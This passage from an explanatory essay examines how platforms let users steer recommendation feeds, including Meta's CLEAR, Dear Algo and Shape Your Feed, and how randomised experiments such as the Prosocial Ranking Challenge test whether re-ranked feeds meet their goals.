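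Equal starting weights don't guarantee equal influence, for the reasons given above. MySky partly addresses this with a panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", that shows how much each part of the ranking contributed to a post's position. A user who finds that engagement determines nearly every position can lower its weight further. This is much more useful than a slider alone, though users have to open the panel and understand it.

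MySky users can choose how much constructiveness counts but can't define it. The project plans to add a language model that scores posts against a description in the user's own words. MySky's makers, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, argue in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that no ranking is free of values, and this applies to MySky's defaults too. Someone who never opens the settings gets a constructiveness weight of 0.50 because the designers thought that was a good place to start.

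Many people would find it easier to choose a floor, such as "at least half of my feed should teach me something", than a learning weight of 0.42, because they can check whether the feed meets the floor. The platform would decide what score counts as educational, check that cut-off against users' own judgements, and find the weight that delivers the requested share. It should warn the user when there aren't enough suitable posts, instead of filling the feed with weak ones.

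Engineers would still have to set the weights for likes, replies, watch time and other engagement signals, and changes to those weights could undo the user's choice. Suppose someone gives learning a weight of 0.5, and the platform later doubles all its engagement weights to improve retention. The user's setting stays at 0.5, but its effective weight falls to about 0.33. In the four-post example, the post about the celebrity quarrel returns to the top. To prevent this, the platform can rescale the combined engagement score to the same spread after every change, before it adds the chosen objective. It can also track each user's average objective score and investigate if the average falls when the user hasn't changed the setting.

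## Carrying the choice through to what is shown

Even if a user gives learning a high weight and the platform scales every score correctly, the feed may not change much. Suitable items may never reach the ranking stage, or they may rank below items that fit the user's old habits. If the platform compensates by promoting every item that matches the user's choice, a single subject can dominate the feed.

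### Items that never reach the ranking

Suppose a user asks for videos about painting, but only three of the 500 candidates selected by retrieval are about painting. Even a very large weight on the user's request can only move those three to the top. Retrieval usually favours items similar to those a person has already engaged with, so the problem is likely to be worst when someone asks for something new.

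Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, measured how much retrieval can leave out. The main tests hid an item that each person later chose, then checked whether it was among 100 candidates. Across eight public datasets of shopping, films and news, the candidates contained only 2% to 19% of the relevant items. For Amazon's film products the figure was 2.95%, so even a perfect ranking would have failed for about 97% of people. The limit is tighter if the ranking model reads only part of the list, because a language model with room for 30 candidates can't promote the one in 31st place.

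Better retrieval doesn't always improve the final recommendations. For beauty products, adding text search brought in more relevant items but didn't improve the top ten. Wang doesn't claim that retrieval matters more than ranking on commercial platforms, which may retrieve a larger share of the relevant items and can learn from live feedback.

### Too little of an interest, then too much

Now suppose a watercolour tutorial does reach the ranking. The user has never watched one, so its predicted engagement is only 0.2, but it scores 0.9 for matching the request. It competes with a football clip of the kind the user often watches, which scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for the match. If the match has a weight of 0.4, the tutorial gets 0.48 and the clip gets 0.58.

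A temporary boost of 0.15 would lift the tutorial to 0.63, above the clip. If the user then enjoys a few tutorials, predicted engagement with tutorials might rise to 0.5, and the next one would score 0.66 without any boost.

If retrieval supplies 200 similar tutorials, the boost puts all of them above the football clip. One way to avoid this is to count the painting videos the user has recently seen and shrink the boost as the count rises. For example, the count could go up by 1 with each painting video and halve every hour, and the boost could be 0.15 ÷ (1 + count). After one tutorial, the boost falls to 0.075 and the next tutorial scores 0.555, just below the football clip. Two hours later, the count is down to 0.25 and the boost is back up to 0.12, so a tutorial scores 0.60 and can rank above the football clip again.

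### How CLEAR handles an added interest

Meta's CLEAR system handles the interests that users add on Instagram and Facebook, and it addresses all of these problems. *CLEAR* gives the example of a user who adds painting as an interest and suppresses reality television.

When the user types "painting", CLEAR converts the text to a standard form and checks it against Meta's policies. If the text fails the check, the user sees an error message. Otherwise, CLEAR stores the interest separately from those its language model has inferred from behaviour. An inferred interest needs at least three supporting events in the user's history and can expire. An added interest needs none and overrides later inferences until the user changes it.

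CLEAR then finds painting videos by searching for the word "painting" and related phrases suited to the user, and by looking for videos whose embeddings are close to the interest's. It can also use a generative model to propose more. Once the user has engaged with some painting videos, it can look for others that appeal to the same kind of viewer. It prepares candidates for older interests in advance but searches for a new interest's candidates immediately. A separate model removes off-topic videos, and the rest join the ordinary candidates.

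CLEAR temporarily boosts videos that match a new interest, at both an early and a late stage of ranking. The boost only helps these videos compete, so CLEAR can also reserve a few of the top places to guarantee that the user sees some of them.

Finally, CLEAR counts how much the user has recently seen of each interest. The count includes painting videos that the ordinary recommender found by itself, because the two sources together could otherwise flood the feed. CLEAR promotes an interest less when its count is high and fetches more videos when the count is low, which keeps the interest from fading after its first few days.

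Meta tested both parts of this last step. In a six-day randomised test, updating the counts in real time instead of daily and adjusting the limits reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%. In another test, Meta replaced a rule that stopped fetching videos for an interest once it reached a certain age. The new rule mainly favoured interests the user had seen least of recently. It led to an 8.34% relative increase in the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds.

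### Which steps make the difference

Meta also measured how much each step contributes to showing people what they ask for. It randomly divided users into five groups, removed one more step for each group than for the last, and checked whether a newly added interest produced at least one matching video on the same day.

| Order of removal | Step removed | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|---|
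| 1 | Ranking boosts | 8.7 percentage points |
| 2 | Reserved places | 11.1 points |
| 3 | Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| 4 | Dedicated retrieval | 13.7 points |
| | All steps | 33.5 points |

Dedicated retrieval has the largest figure, but the figures depend on the order in which parts are removed. The invented numbers below illustrate why. In this example, boosts and reserved places count as one kind of ranking help.

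| Dedicated retrieval | Ranking help | Interests with a matching video |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |

Removing ranking help first loses 20 points (80 − 60), and then removing retrieval loses another 14. In the opposite order, removing retrieval loses 30 points and removing ranking help loses only 4, because there is little left to promote. The total is 34 points either way. Meta removed retrieval last, so the 13.7-point drop it measured may understate retrieval's contribution to the complete system. On a stricter measure, which required a match within the first 16 videos, boosts, reserved places and retrieval each accounted for 12 to 13 points.

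In ordinary use, among people who went on to watch more than ten videos, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they added them. The test used a slightly narrower definition, but if its complete system performed about as well, roughly 46% of interests would have received a match with every step switched off. A platform that reported only the 79.6% would therefore take credit for many videos that users would have seen anyway.

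One video is also a low bar. For 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations, or one video in 20, which is a better sign that CLEAR changes the feed noticeably.

Some of these matches are wrong. Twice a week, Meta uses a different model to review the videos in a sample of about 8,000 video-interest pairs, and in the latest round the model classified 87.2% of the views as on topic. If every interest counted as a success had received only one video, and those videos were on topic at the same rate, the true same-day figure would be about 69% instead of 79.6%.

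### Wrong guesses and suppressed interests

People need to remove interests as well as add them, partly because CLEAR sometimes infers the wrong ones. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. They gave the following reasons for rejecting the others.

| Reason | Share of rejected interests |
|---|---|
| Had viewed such content without being personally interested | 41% |
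| The interest had been temporary | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | About 9% |

The largest group is an everyday example of engagement misleading a recommender. CLEAR displays an inferred interest only if the person's history contains evidence for it, but that check can't catch these errors because the person did watch the videos. The person has to say that the videos don't reflect what they want.

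When a user suppresses reality television, CLEAR stores the decision so that later viewing can't reverse it. After retrieval, a filter removes videos from the matching content groups. The filter can miss related material, such as an interview with a reality star that the system has filed under celebrity news. Meta therefore also tested a step that lowers the ranking of ordinary recommendations similar to the suppressed interest.

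| Time after suppression | Fall in suppressed interests that reappeared |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

These are relative reductions compared with the filter alone. If half of all suppressed interests had reappeared on the first day with the filter alone, for example, the extra step would have lowered that to about 44%. The benefit lasted for at least four weeks, but Meta doesn't give the underlying rates, and users who keep seeing reality television may still be dissatisfied even if the extra step made it less likely to reappear.

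### More likes, less viewing time

People had mixed reactions to the videos that matched interests they had added. Meta compared these videos with other recommendations shown to the same group of users, and with videos that people watched through Instagram's search.

| Measure | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as many |
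| Positive feedback taps for each negative one | 6.44 against 2.95 | – |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points more | 8.4 points fewer |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

These comparisons are descriptive. Meta didn't choose at random which videos counted as matches, so the matching videos may differ from the others in length, subject or quality. For example, painting tutorials might get more likes and shorter views than football clips even among people who had never asked for either.

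The results are compatible with CLEAR working as intended. Other recommendations were chosen largely for predicted engagement, while some matching videos had extra help, so the matching videos' lower viewing time is unsurprising. Likes and positive feedback may also be better evidence than viewing time of what people value. But the skips are a reason for caution, because some people may have asked for subjects they don't enjoy in practice, or received poor examples of them.

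The effect on total viewing could be small. If matching videos make up 5% of a feed and people watch each for 10% less time, average viewing time per video falls by about 0.5%. Meta would need a randomised comparison of whole feeds to find out whether people also watch fewer videos or return less often.

### Two other designs at Meta

*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Threads carries out written requests. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, which accepts text, speech and taps on feedback buttons. The table compares the two systems' designs with CLEAR's.

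| | CLEAR | Dear Algo | Shape Your Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A named interest | A search plan with required and excluded tags | A written profile of likes and dislikes |
| How it finds more items | Several kinds of dedicated retrieval | It reruns the plan on new posts | It builds a store of candidates for each new interest |
| How it changes the order | Boosts and reserved places | It sends candidates to the ordinary ranking, sometimes after a language model has checked them | It removes poor matches, then combines match and engagement scores |
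| Main randomised test | Removing steps one by one | Using the language-model check or not | The full system against the ordinary feed |

Dear Algo converts a request into a plan that a conventional search system can run. If someone asks for more women's basketball analysis but fewer score spoilers, the plan requires tags for women's basketball and analysis and excludes a tag for spoilers. A language model has to interpret the request only once, and the plan can then find new posts for several days. This saves computing power, but the plan can use only a fixed set of tags, so it can't exclude spoilers if Threads has no tag for them.

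Dear Algo favours precision, because a misunderstood request could bring in unwanted posts repeatedly. In an audit, human raters agreed that 84 of the 89 posts the system's language-model judge had accepted were relevant (94.4%). Because the judge is strict, it accepted only 84 of the 176 relevant posts in a sample that deliberately included many borderline cases. The raters often disagreed with one another, and an analysis that adjusted for each rater's strictness put the precision at 88.0%.

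Wang and colleagues then tested a language model that checks candidates before they enter the feed. They randomly assigned candidates for the same request to a path with or without this check. Among the posts the judge assessed, 2.80% were irrelevant with the check and 4.78% without it. When the researchers compared posts from the same viewing session, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The checked path also supplied far fewer posts, 3,770 compared with 50,922.

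Shape Your Feed gives every candidate post a match score, which is negative if the post conflicts with the user's stated preferences. It first removes posts that score below a threshold, however engaging they are, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of match score and predicted engagement. A separate match score is necessary because the ordinary predictions hardly reflect stated preferences. At the 90th percentile, the predicted chance that a user would press "Show less" was 0.199 for posts that conflicted with their stated preferences and 0.208 for posts that agreed with them.

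Xu and colleagues tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. One version only added feedback buttons, which a language model wrote for each post. The full version also used people's answers to find, remove and reorder posts. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the ordinary feed.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
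| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

With better feedback buttons, people said more about what they wanted, but their feeds measurably improved only when the system acted on their answers. The test covered only feedback buttons, so it doesn't show how well the system carries out typed or spoken requests. People who never give feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking.

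### What a before-and-after comparison can show

*Dear Algo* also examined whether people used Threads more after making a request. It compared the seven days before a request with the seven days after, counting each hour in which someone used the app as one session. Everyone in the comparison had gone at least 28 days without making another request.

| Type of request | People | Sessions before | Sessions after | Change |
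|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own public post | 40,376 | 37.26 | 39.63 | +6.36% |
| Repost of someone else's request | 47,412 | 35.98 | 37.47 | +4.15% |
| Private request | 43,608 | 22.45 | 24.39 | +8.61% |

The increases can't be credited to Dear Algo, because there was no comparison group. Someone might ask for basketball just as the playoffs begin, when they would have opened Threads more often anyway. Others might make a request after an unusually quiet week and then return to their normal level of use. But if people tend to make requests during unusually busy weeks, their use would normally fall afterwards, and the true benefit could be larger than the increases in the table.

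The comparison makes it unlikely that use fell much on average after a request, unless something else was raising use at the same time. Reports of bad posts didn't change significantly either, but they were so rare (at most 0.036 per 1,000 posts seen) that this is weak reassurance. Neither measure shows whether people received what they asked for.

Wang and colleagues propose a better test, in which Threads would randomly switch stored plans on for some people or requests and off for others. The test would mainly measure whether the feed fulfilled the request, and secondarily how much people used the app. Threads would have to ignore some genuine requests, so it should ask people to take part and keep the test short.

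### From interests to objectives

CLEAR's results concern interests, which are narrower than objectives. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't even use Instagram's feature to ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

For an objective such as learning, retrieval would have to change first. A system can find painting videos by looking near a known example because they are similar to one another, but educational videos are scattered across subjects such as painting, chemistry, bicycle repair and local politics. A search for "learning" might return only videos about study techniques. A platform could score every item for educational value in advance and retrieve the highest-scoring ones within each of the user's interests. It could also use CTRL-Rec's efficient retrieval to search the whole collection. Film experiments by Zhou and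 colleagues support labelling in advance, because steering improved significantly when each film's description explicitly covered the quality users had asked for.

CLEAR's ranking boost for painting is temporary because the ordinary recommender soon learns from the user's reactions to find painting videos. But if someone chose learning because they watch too much celebrity gossip, the recommender has already learned from that habit, and further clicks may only train it to offer gossip with educational titles. The learning score should therefore keep its weight for as long as the objective is active.

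Exposure control would also work differently. Limiting painting to a modest share of the feed makes sense, but someone who chooses learning may want most of the feed to be educational. The platform should set a minimum share for the objective as a whole and limit each subject within it, so that the user doesn't get 30 chess lessons in a row. If the user wants a mixture, the platform could alternate objective-based and ordinary recommendations, as Zhou and colleagues suggest.

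Suppressing unwanted posts is harder still. If a user wants a calmer feed, filtering posts by topic would remove useful explanations along with the insults, so the system has to recognise tone separately from subject. It should also check a sample of removed posts, because users who never saw a useful post can't report that it was wrongly removed.

### How a user could check that a setting works

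Since June 2026, Instagram has labeled posts that it recommends because of an interest the user listed, with text such as "From Running" (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). A user who adds painting to their interests can look for the label and judge whether the posts fit. The label doesn't prove that the setting changed the recommendations, since the ordinary recommender might have chosen the same post. Labels also can't show which posts were removed because the user asked to see less of a topic.

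A better check is for the user to count how many of 100 recommendations match before changing a setting, and how many of 100 match afterwards. A rise from 5 to 12 could easily be chance, but a rise from 5 to 20 probably isn't. During the count, the user should treat matching and other posts alike, because lingering on painting videos would also lead the recommender to show more of them. Switching the setting off and on again a few times would help rule out a coincidence, such as a new painting trend.

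In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) controlled for behaviour more carefully by copying the viewing histories of automated TikTok accounts to new accounts, which then behaved differently. In the first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each cooking video but then marked it "Not interested", so the explicit signal outweighed the viewing time.

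The effect didn't always last. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching videos about it again. The researchers counted how often these accounts then received significantly more of these videos than accounts that kept rejecting the topic.

| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
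| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

This may be a reasonable response to a change of mind about cooking, but it could undo someone's decision to stop gambling after a brief lapse. That is a good reason to store suppressions separately from behaviour, as CLEAR does. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results, because the study's accounts followed one topic at a time and rejected it more consistently than most people would.

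Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits more than three and a half years later and found that the results were hard to reproduce and that TikTok's behaviour had changed. Users and researchers should therefore repeat their checks after major updates.

None of these checks can show whether a missing item could ever appear. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, propose measuring the share of unseen items that a person could get recommended by changing their ratings. Suppose a system shows only the best match, and describes three videos by their humour and information: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A viewer who weights both equally gives them scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The third video loses, and it would lose under any other mix of non-negative weights. Outsiders would struggle to discover this from a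 feed, but a platform could calculate it from its own model and publish the share of educational videos that viewers can reach through its settings.

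## Testing whether the feed serves the objective

Even a feed full of educational posts may teach people very little. To find out whether a learning feed works, the platform has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't, and measure how much they learn using something other than its own scores.

### A plan for testing a learning feed

The platform should first write down what users meant by the objective they chose, then find a measure of success that fits that meaning. Someone who picks "learning" may want to understand the news or to repair a bicycle, and a quiz on current affairs would not measure progress in bicycle repair.

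| Possible measure | What a rise would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average learning score of the posts shown | The ranking works as designed | It is the number the ranking tries to raise |
| Time spent on educational posts | People watch what the feed offers | Some of it may be entertainment with an educational title |
| "Have you learned something useful here in the last two weeks?" | People feel they have learned | They may be wrong |
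| A short quiz on the user's chosen subject | People know more | It covers only part of what they wanted |

The average learning score can't show success, because it would rise even if the scorer favoured the wrong posts.

Users' impressions of a feed can also mislead. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three short posts, and stated their beliefs again. Some feeds favoured posts that appealed to people who shared the reader's politics. Those feeds left people with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other ranking in the experiment, yet readers rated them as more "insightful". A three-post feed doesn't closely resemble a real one, but the result is a good reason to pair the survey question with a quiz. The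 quiz should cover the whole subject rather than the posts in the learning feed, because only people given that feed will have seen them.

The plan also needs limits on harm and lost users. For example, the platform might allow reports of harmful posts to rise by at most 5%, and the number of people who return each week to fall by at most 1%. A measured fall of 0.4%, give or take 1%, wouldn't meet the second limit, because the true fall could be 1.4%.

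The platform should invite people who have chosen learning as their objective to join a trial. A random half would get the learning feed immediately, and the other half would get an ordinary feed for three months before switching to the learning feed. Simply comparing people who chose learning with people who didn't would reveal little about the setting's effect, because the two groups differ to begin with.

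The trial should run for at least three months, because users generally take about that long to adjust to a change in ranking, according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The platform should measure learning before the trial and every few weeks during it. If the benefit is large in the first month and nearly gone by the third, novelty probably produced most of it. The platform should also publish its main measure in advance, because if it checks 20 unrelated measures, about one is likely to look significant by chance.

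### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge followed much of this plan, except that researchers chose the objectives. They invited proposals for better feed rankings, asked a panel of academics to judge them, and tested three along with two rankings of their own. All five promoted "prosocial" posts, meaning posts that are informative, constructive, or appealing across political divides.

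The final sample was 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group with ordinary feeds. They added the same short delay for everyone, so a slow page couldn't affect one group more than another.

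The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The researchers measured it by combining ratings of each party's voters with answers about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The table shows changes measured in standard deviations, and asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience |
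|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* |
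| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Polarisation fell overall by about 0.03 standard deviations. The difference in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which Stray and colleagues compare to two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. This comparison makes a small change sound large, since the average difference was about 40 degrees. The change in warmth ratings alone was also not significant at the 5% level, and only the combined index was.

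Reported experience got slightly worse. The team measured this by asking people whether they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a bad experience, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The measure fell more than polarisation did, with the same margin of error, so the evidence for this decline is stronger. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which insert posts from accounts that people don't follow. The team's summary, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users, or that news about political opponents is "kind of a downer".

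The rankings had no measurable effect on well-being. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a substantial average benefit or harm is unlikely. The rankings also didn't significantly change empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, though trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Add News was meant to increase political knowledge, but people who received it were no better at telling real headlines from false ones. A platform that offers a learning feed should take that result seriously, even though a handful of headlines is a crude test of knowledge.

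Changes in time spent varied by platform.

| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Average minutes per day | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | 5.6 | −7% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | 1.8 | −11% |
| X | +0.32 | 3.0 | +11% |

The changes are only a few seconds a day, but as percentages they would matter to any of these companies. The team doesn't know why time on X rose instead of falling. The size of the increase is also doubtful. The paper reports almost the same changes for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone as in its totals, and its separate estimates for the five rankings on X average only +0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The published totals may therefore mainly describe the Uprank Bridging rankings, though Challenging Stereotypes and Add News also reduced time on Facebook and increased it on X.

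The researchers, rather than the participants, decided that less polarisation was desirable and changed the feeds accordingly, so the results show what re-ranking can do to people who never asked for it. Someone who picks a calmer feed might respond more strongly because they want it to work, or less strongly because they had already unfollowed the people who annoyed them. The decline in reported experience might shrink or disappear if only people who wanted more news received it.

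### Why similar experiments found different effects

Two other experiments from 2024 tested similar ideas, and their results seem more impressive at first. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed the feeds of X users in the summer before the election. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, *Nature*, 2026) compared three feeds on Bluesky.

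| | Prosocial Ranking Challenge | X experiment | Bluesky experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9,386 | 1,256 | 2,000 |
| Length of the change | Six months | Seven days | Eight weeks |
| What changed | More prosocial posts | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Less from extreme and very frequent posters |
| Compared with | Ordinary feeds | Ordinary feed | An engagement-based feed and a chronological one |
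| Main outcome | Feelings about both parties | Warmth towards the other party | What people saw, and what they thought others believed |

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to look for eight attitudes in political posts, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. Another group saw 23% more than its control group and became 2.48 degrees colder.

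The 2.11 degrees isn't directly comparable with the Challenge's 1.5, because the Challenge measured the difference between people's feelings about the two parties. Roughly half of its effect came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards the other side probably rose by less than one degree. That would make the effect on X more than twice as large.

One likely reason is that the X experiment changed much more of what its participants saw. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and asked them to use X only in a web browser, where the extension worked. Participants had X open for about 44 minutes a day on average. In the group shown fewer hostile posts, the extension moved about 85 of them down each person's feed every day. In the Challenge, the average participant spent less than nine minutes a day on all three sites combined,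 and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. Participants who hadn't used X before the Challenge showed a smaller fall in polarisation (0.015), which could have been due to chance.

Timing may matter too. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people right after a week with the new feed, while the Challenge combined a survey before the election with one in January. A strong first-week effect could fade as people get used to the feed. Chance could also explain the difference, since the true effect on X could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

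The X experiment also shows that results can depend on when researchers ask about emotions. In short surveys inside the feed, the group with fewer hostile posts rated its anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and its sadness nearly 4 points lower. When the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, the groups' emotions didn't differ significantly. So the feed worked for a user who wanted to feel calmer while scrolling, but there is no good evidence that it worked for one who wanted a calmer week.

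Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their study was too small to rule out a substantial one. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 38% less than the control group (0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74%). A platform would want a much larger test before concluding that showing fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement.

The Bluesky researchers built all three feeds themselves. Their redesigned feed started from the engagement ranking, then moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from accounts that post more than five times a day, and up if they were constructive. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more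 after it.

The redesigned feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed. Its ranking demoted both toxic posts and the loudest accounts, but Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) presents the drop in toxicity as a side effect of demoting the accounts. As a referee for *Nature* pointed out, counting toxic posts is close to checking that the ranking worked as designed.

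That check was still worth making, because the redesigned feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, even though it was supposed to promote such content. Brady found that about 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking favours. Very frequent posters also wrote more than their share of constructive posts, so ranking their posts lower removed some of the best material. A learning feed could fail in the same way if, for example, a limit on frequent posters removed posts by the most active science teachers.

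People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They were also less accurate about how others judged toxic posts, although the university's two accounts disagree about the direction of the error. After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This result is encouraging but less certain than the main ones because it came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers also excluded people who missed too many surveys or weeks of use, and people who abandon a feed probably enjoyed it least. Relaxing the exclusion rules didn't change the study's main conclusions.

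The experiment found no significant change in what people liked, shared or posted. For most kinds of divisive content, though, the data were consistent with engagement falling by as much as about 50–70% or rising by as much as 100–175%. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about what feeds contain and how people see each other than about how people behave.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

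A platform can also change a feed for a good purpose and get the opposite result. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

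The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, and overall use stayed nearly 1% higher for about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders gave it new evidence of that interest, and it adjusted what it recommended. In the eight weeks afterwards, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations and books a 2.4% smaller share.

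The increase in use is convincing because the platform assigned the boost at random. The explanation is less certain. It fits the finding that live-stream viewing, which the boost didn't affect, stayed the same. But the researchers also predicted that the recommender would learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the differences between people with different levels of earlier exposure weren't significant. The researchers can't entirely rule out that the videos worked as advertisements for the platform. The figures also imply that one short video nearly doubled night use among the people who received it because of the boost, which is hard to believe.

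If the platform had counted only the reminders it delivered, the campaign would have looked like a success. Even night use is only a proxy for sleep, which nobody measured. A trial of a chosen objective should therefore measure the outcome itself and continue for several weeks after the change ends. It should also track the rest of the feed, because a user's clicks on a few lively history videos in a learning feed could lead the ordinary recommender to show more battle scenes, even after the user switched learning off.

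### How many people a test needs

The effects in these experiments are small, so detecting them takes many people. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

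| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Halving the effect a test needs to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. The table counts only people who finish, and many don't. More than 17,000 people installed the Challenge's extension, but only 3,739 answered its final survey, and recruitment cost over $400,000. If 40% of participants finish, a test that needs 6,300 people per group has to start with almost 16,000 per group.

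Surveying the same people more than once reduces these sample sizes. Most of the variation in political feelings is between people, and someone who dislikes the other party in September will probably still dislike it in January. Adjusting for each person's first answer removes much of that variation. If answers before and after the change have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 0.36, which reduces the 17,400 people per group to about 6,300. A correlation of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.75, which still leaves about 13,000. Repeating the survey several times after the change reduces the required sample further by averaging out day-to-day variation in people's answers.

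About 5,000 participants in the Challenge answered at least one follow-up survey. A simple comparison of their final answers would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations, too large to detect the effect. Stray and colleagues cut the margin to about 0.024 by comparing people with their own earlier answers. A simple comparison would have needed roughly seven times as many people to achieve that.

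Even so, the Challenge had 80% power to detect only combined effects of about 0.034 or more, and single-ranking effects of about 0.05 or more. Three rankings that showed no significant effect may therefore still have worked. The overall estimate of 0.027 could also be somewhat too high, because a small effect is more likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates it.

A feed can change narrow outcomes more easily than broad ones. It strongly affects how someone feels while scrolling, but their general well-being also depends on their health, work, money and family. Suppose a calmer feed reduces irritation during use by 0.3 standard deviations, and only a tenth of that carries over into general well-being. The platform could detect the change in irritation with about 175 people per group, but it would need about 17,400 per group to detect the change in well-being.

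The Bluesky researchers had planned to measure partisan animosity with about 530 people per group. Before the study began, two referees objected that the sample was too small, and one noted that a much larger study had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. Brady replaced animosity with people's perceptions of how polarised others were. A third referee accepted the revised plan but called such perceptions "lower hanging fruit", easier to change but less important than how people vote or behave.

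When a user has chosen an objective, the narrow outcome is often the right one to measure because it is what they asked for. A person who wants to learn bicycle repair hasn't asked the platform to make them happier in general. The platform should use learning as the main measure. It should also measure well-being to check for serious harm, but it shouldn't count unchanged well-being as a failure.

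### What tests of individual users miss

All the experiments above changed feeds for a small share of users, so they couldn't measure how creators would respond to a platform-wide change. Stray and colleagues expect such a change to bring larger benefits, because journalists and politicians might write more constructive posts. But creators might also learn to game the scorer.

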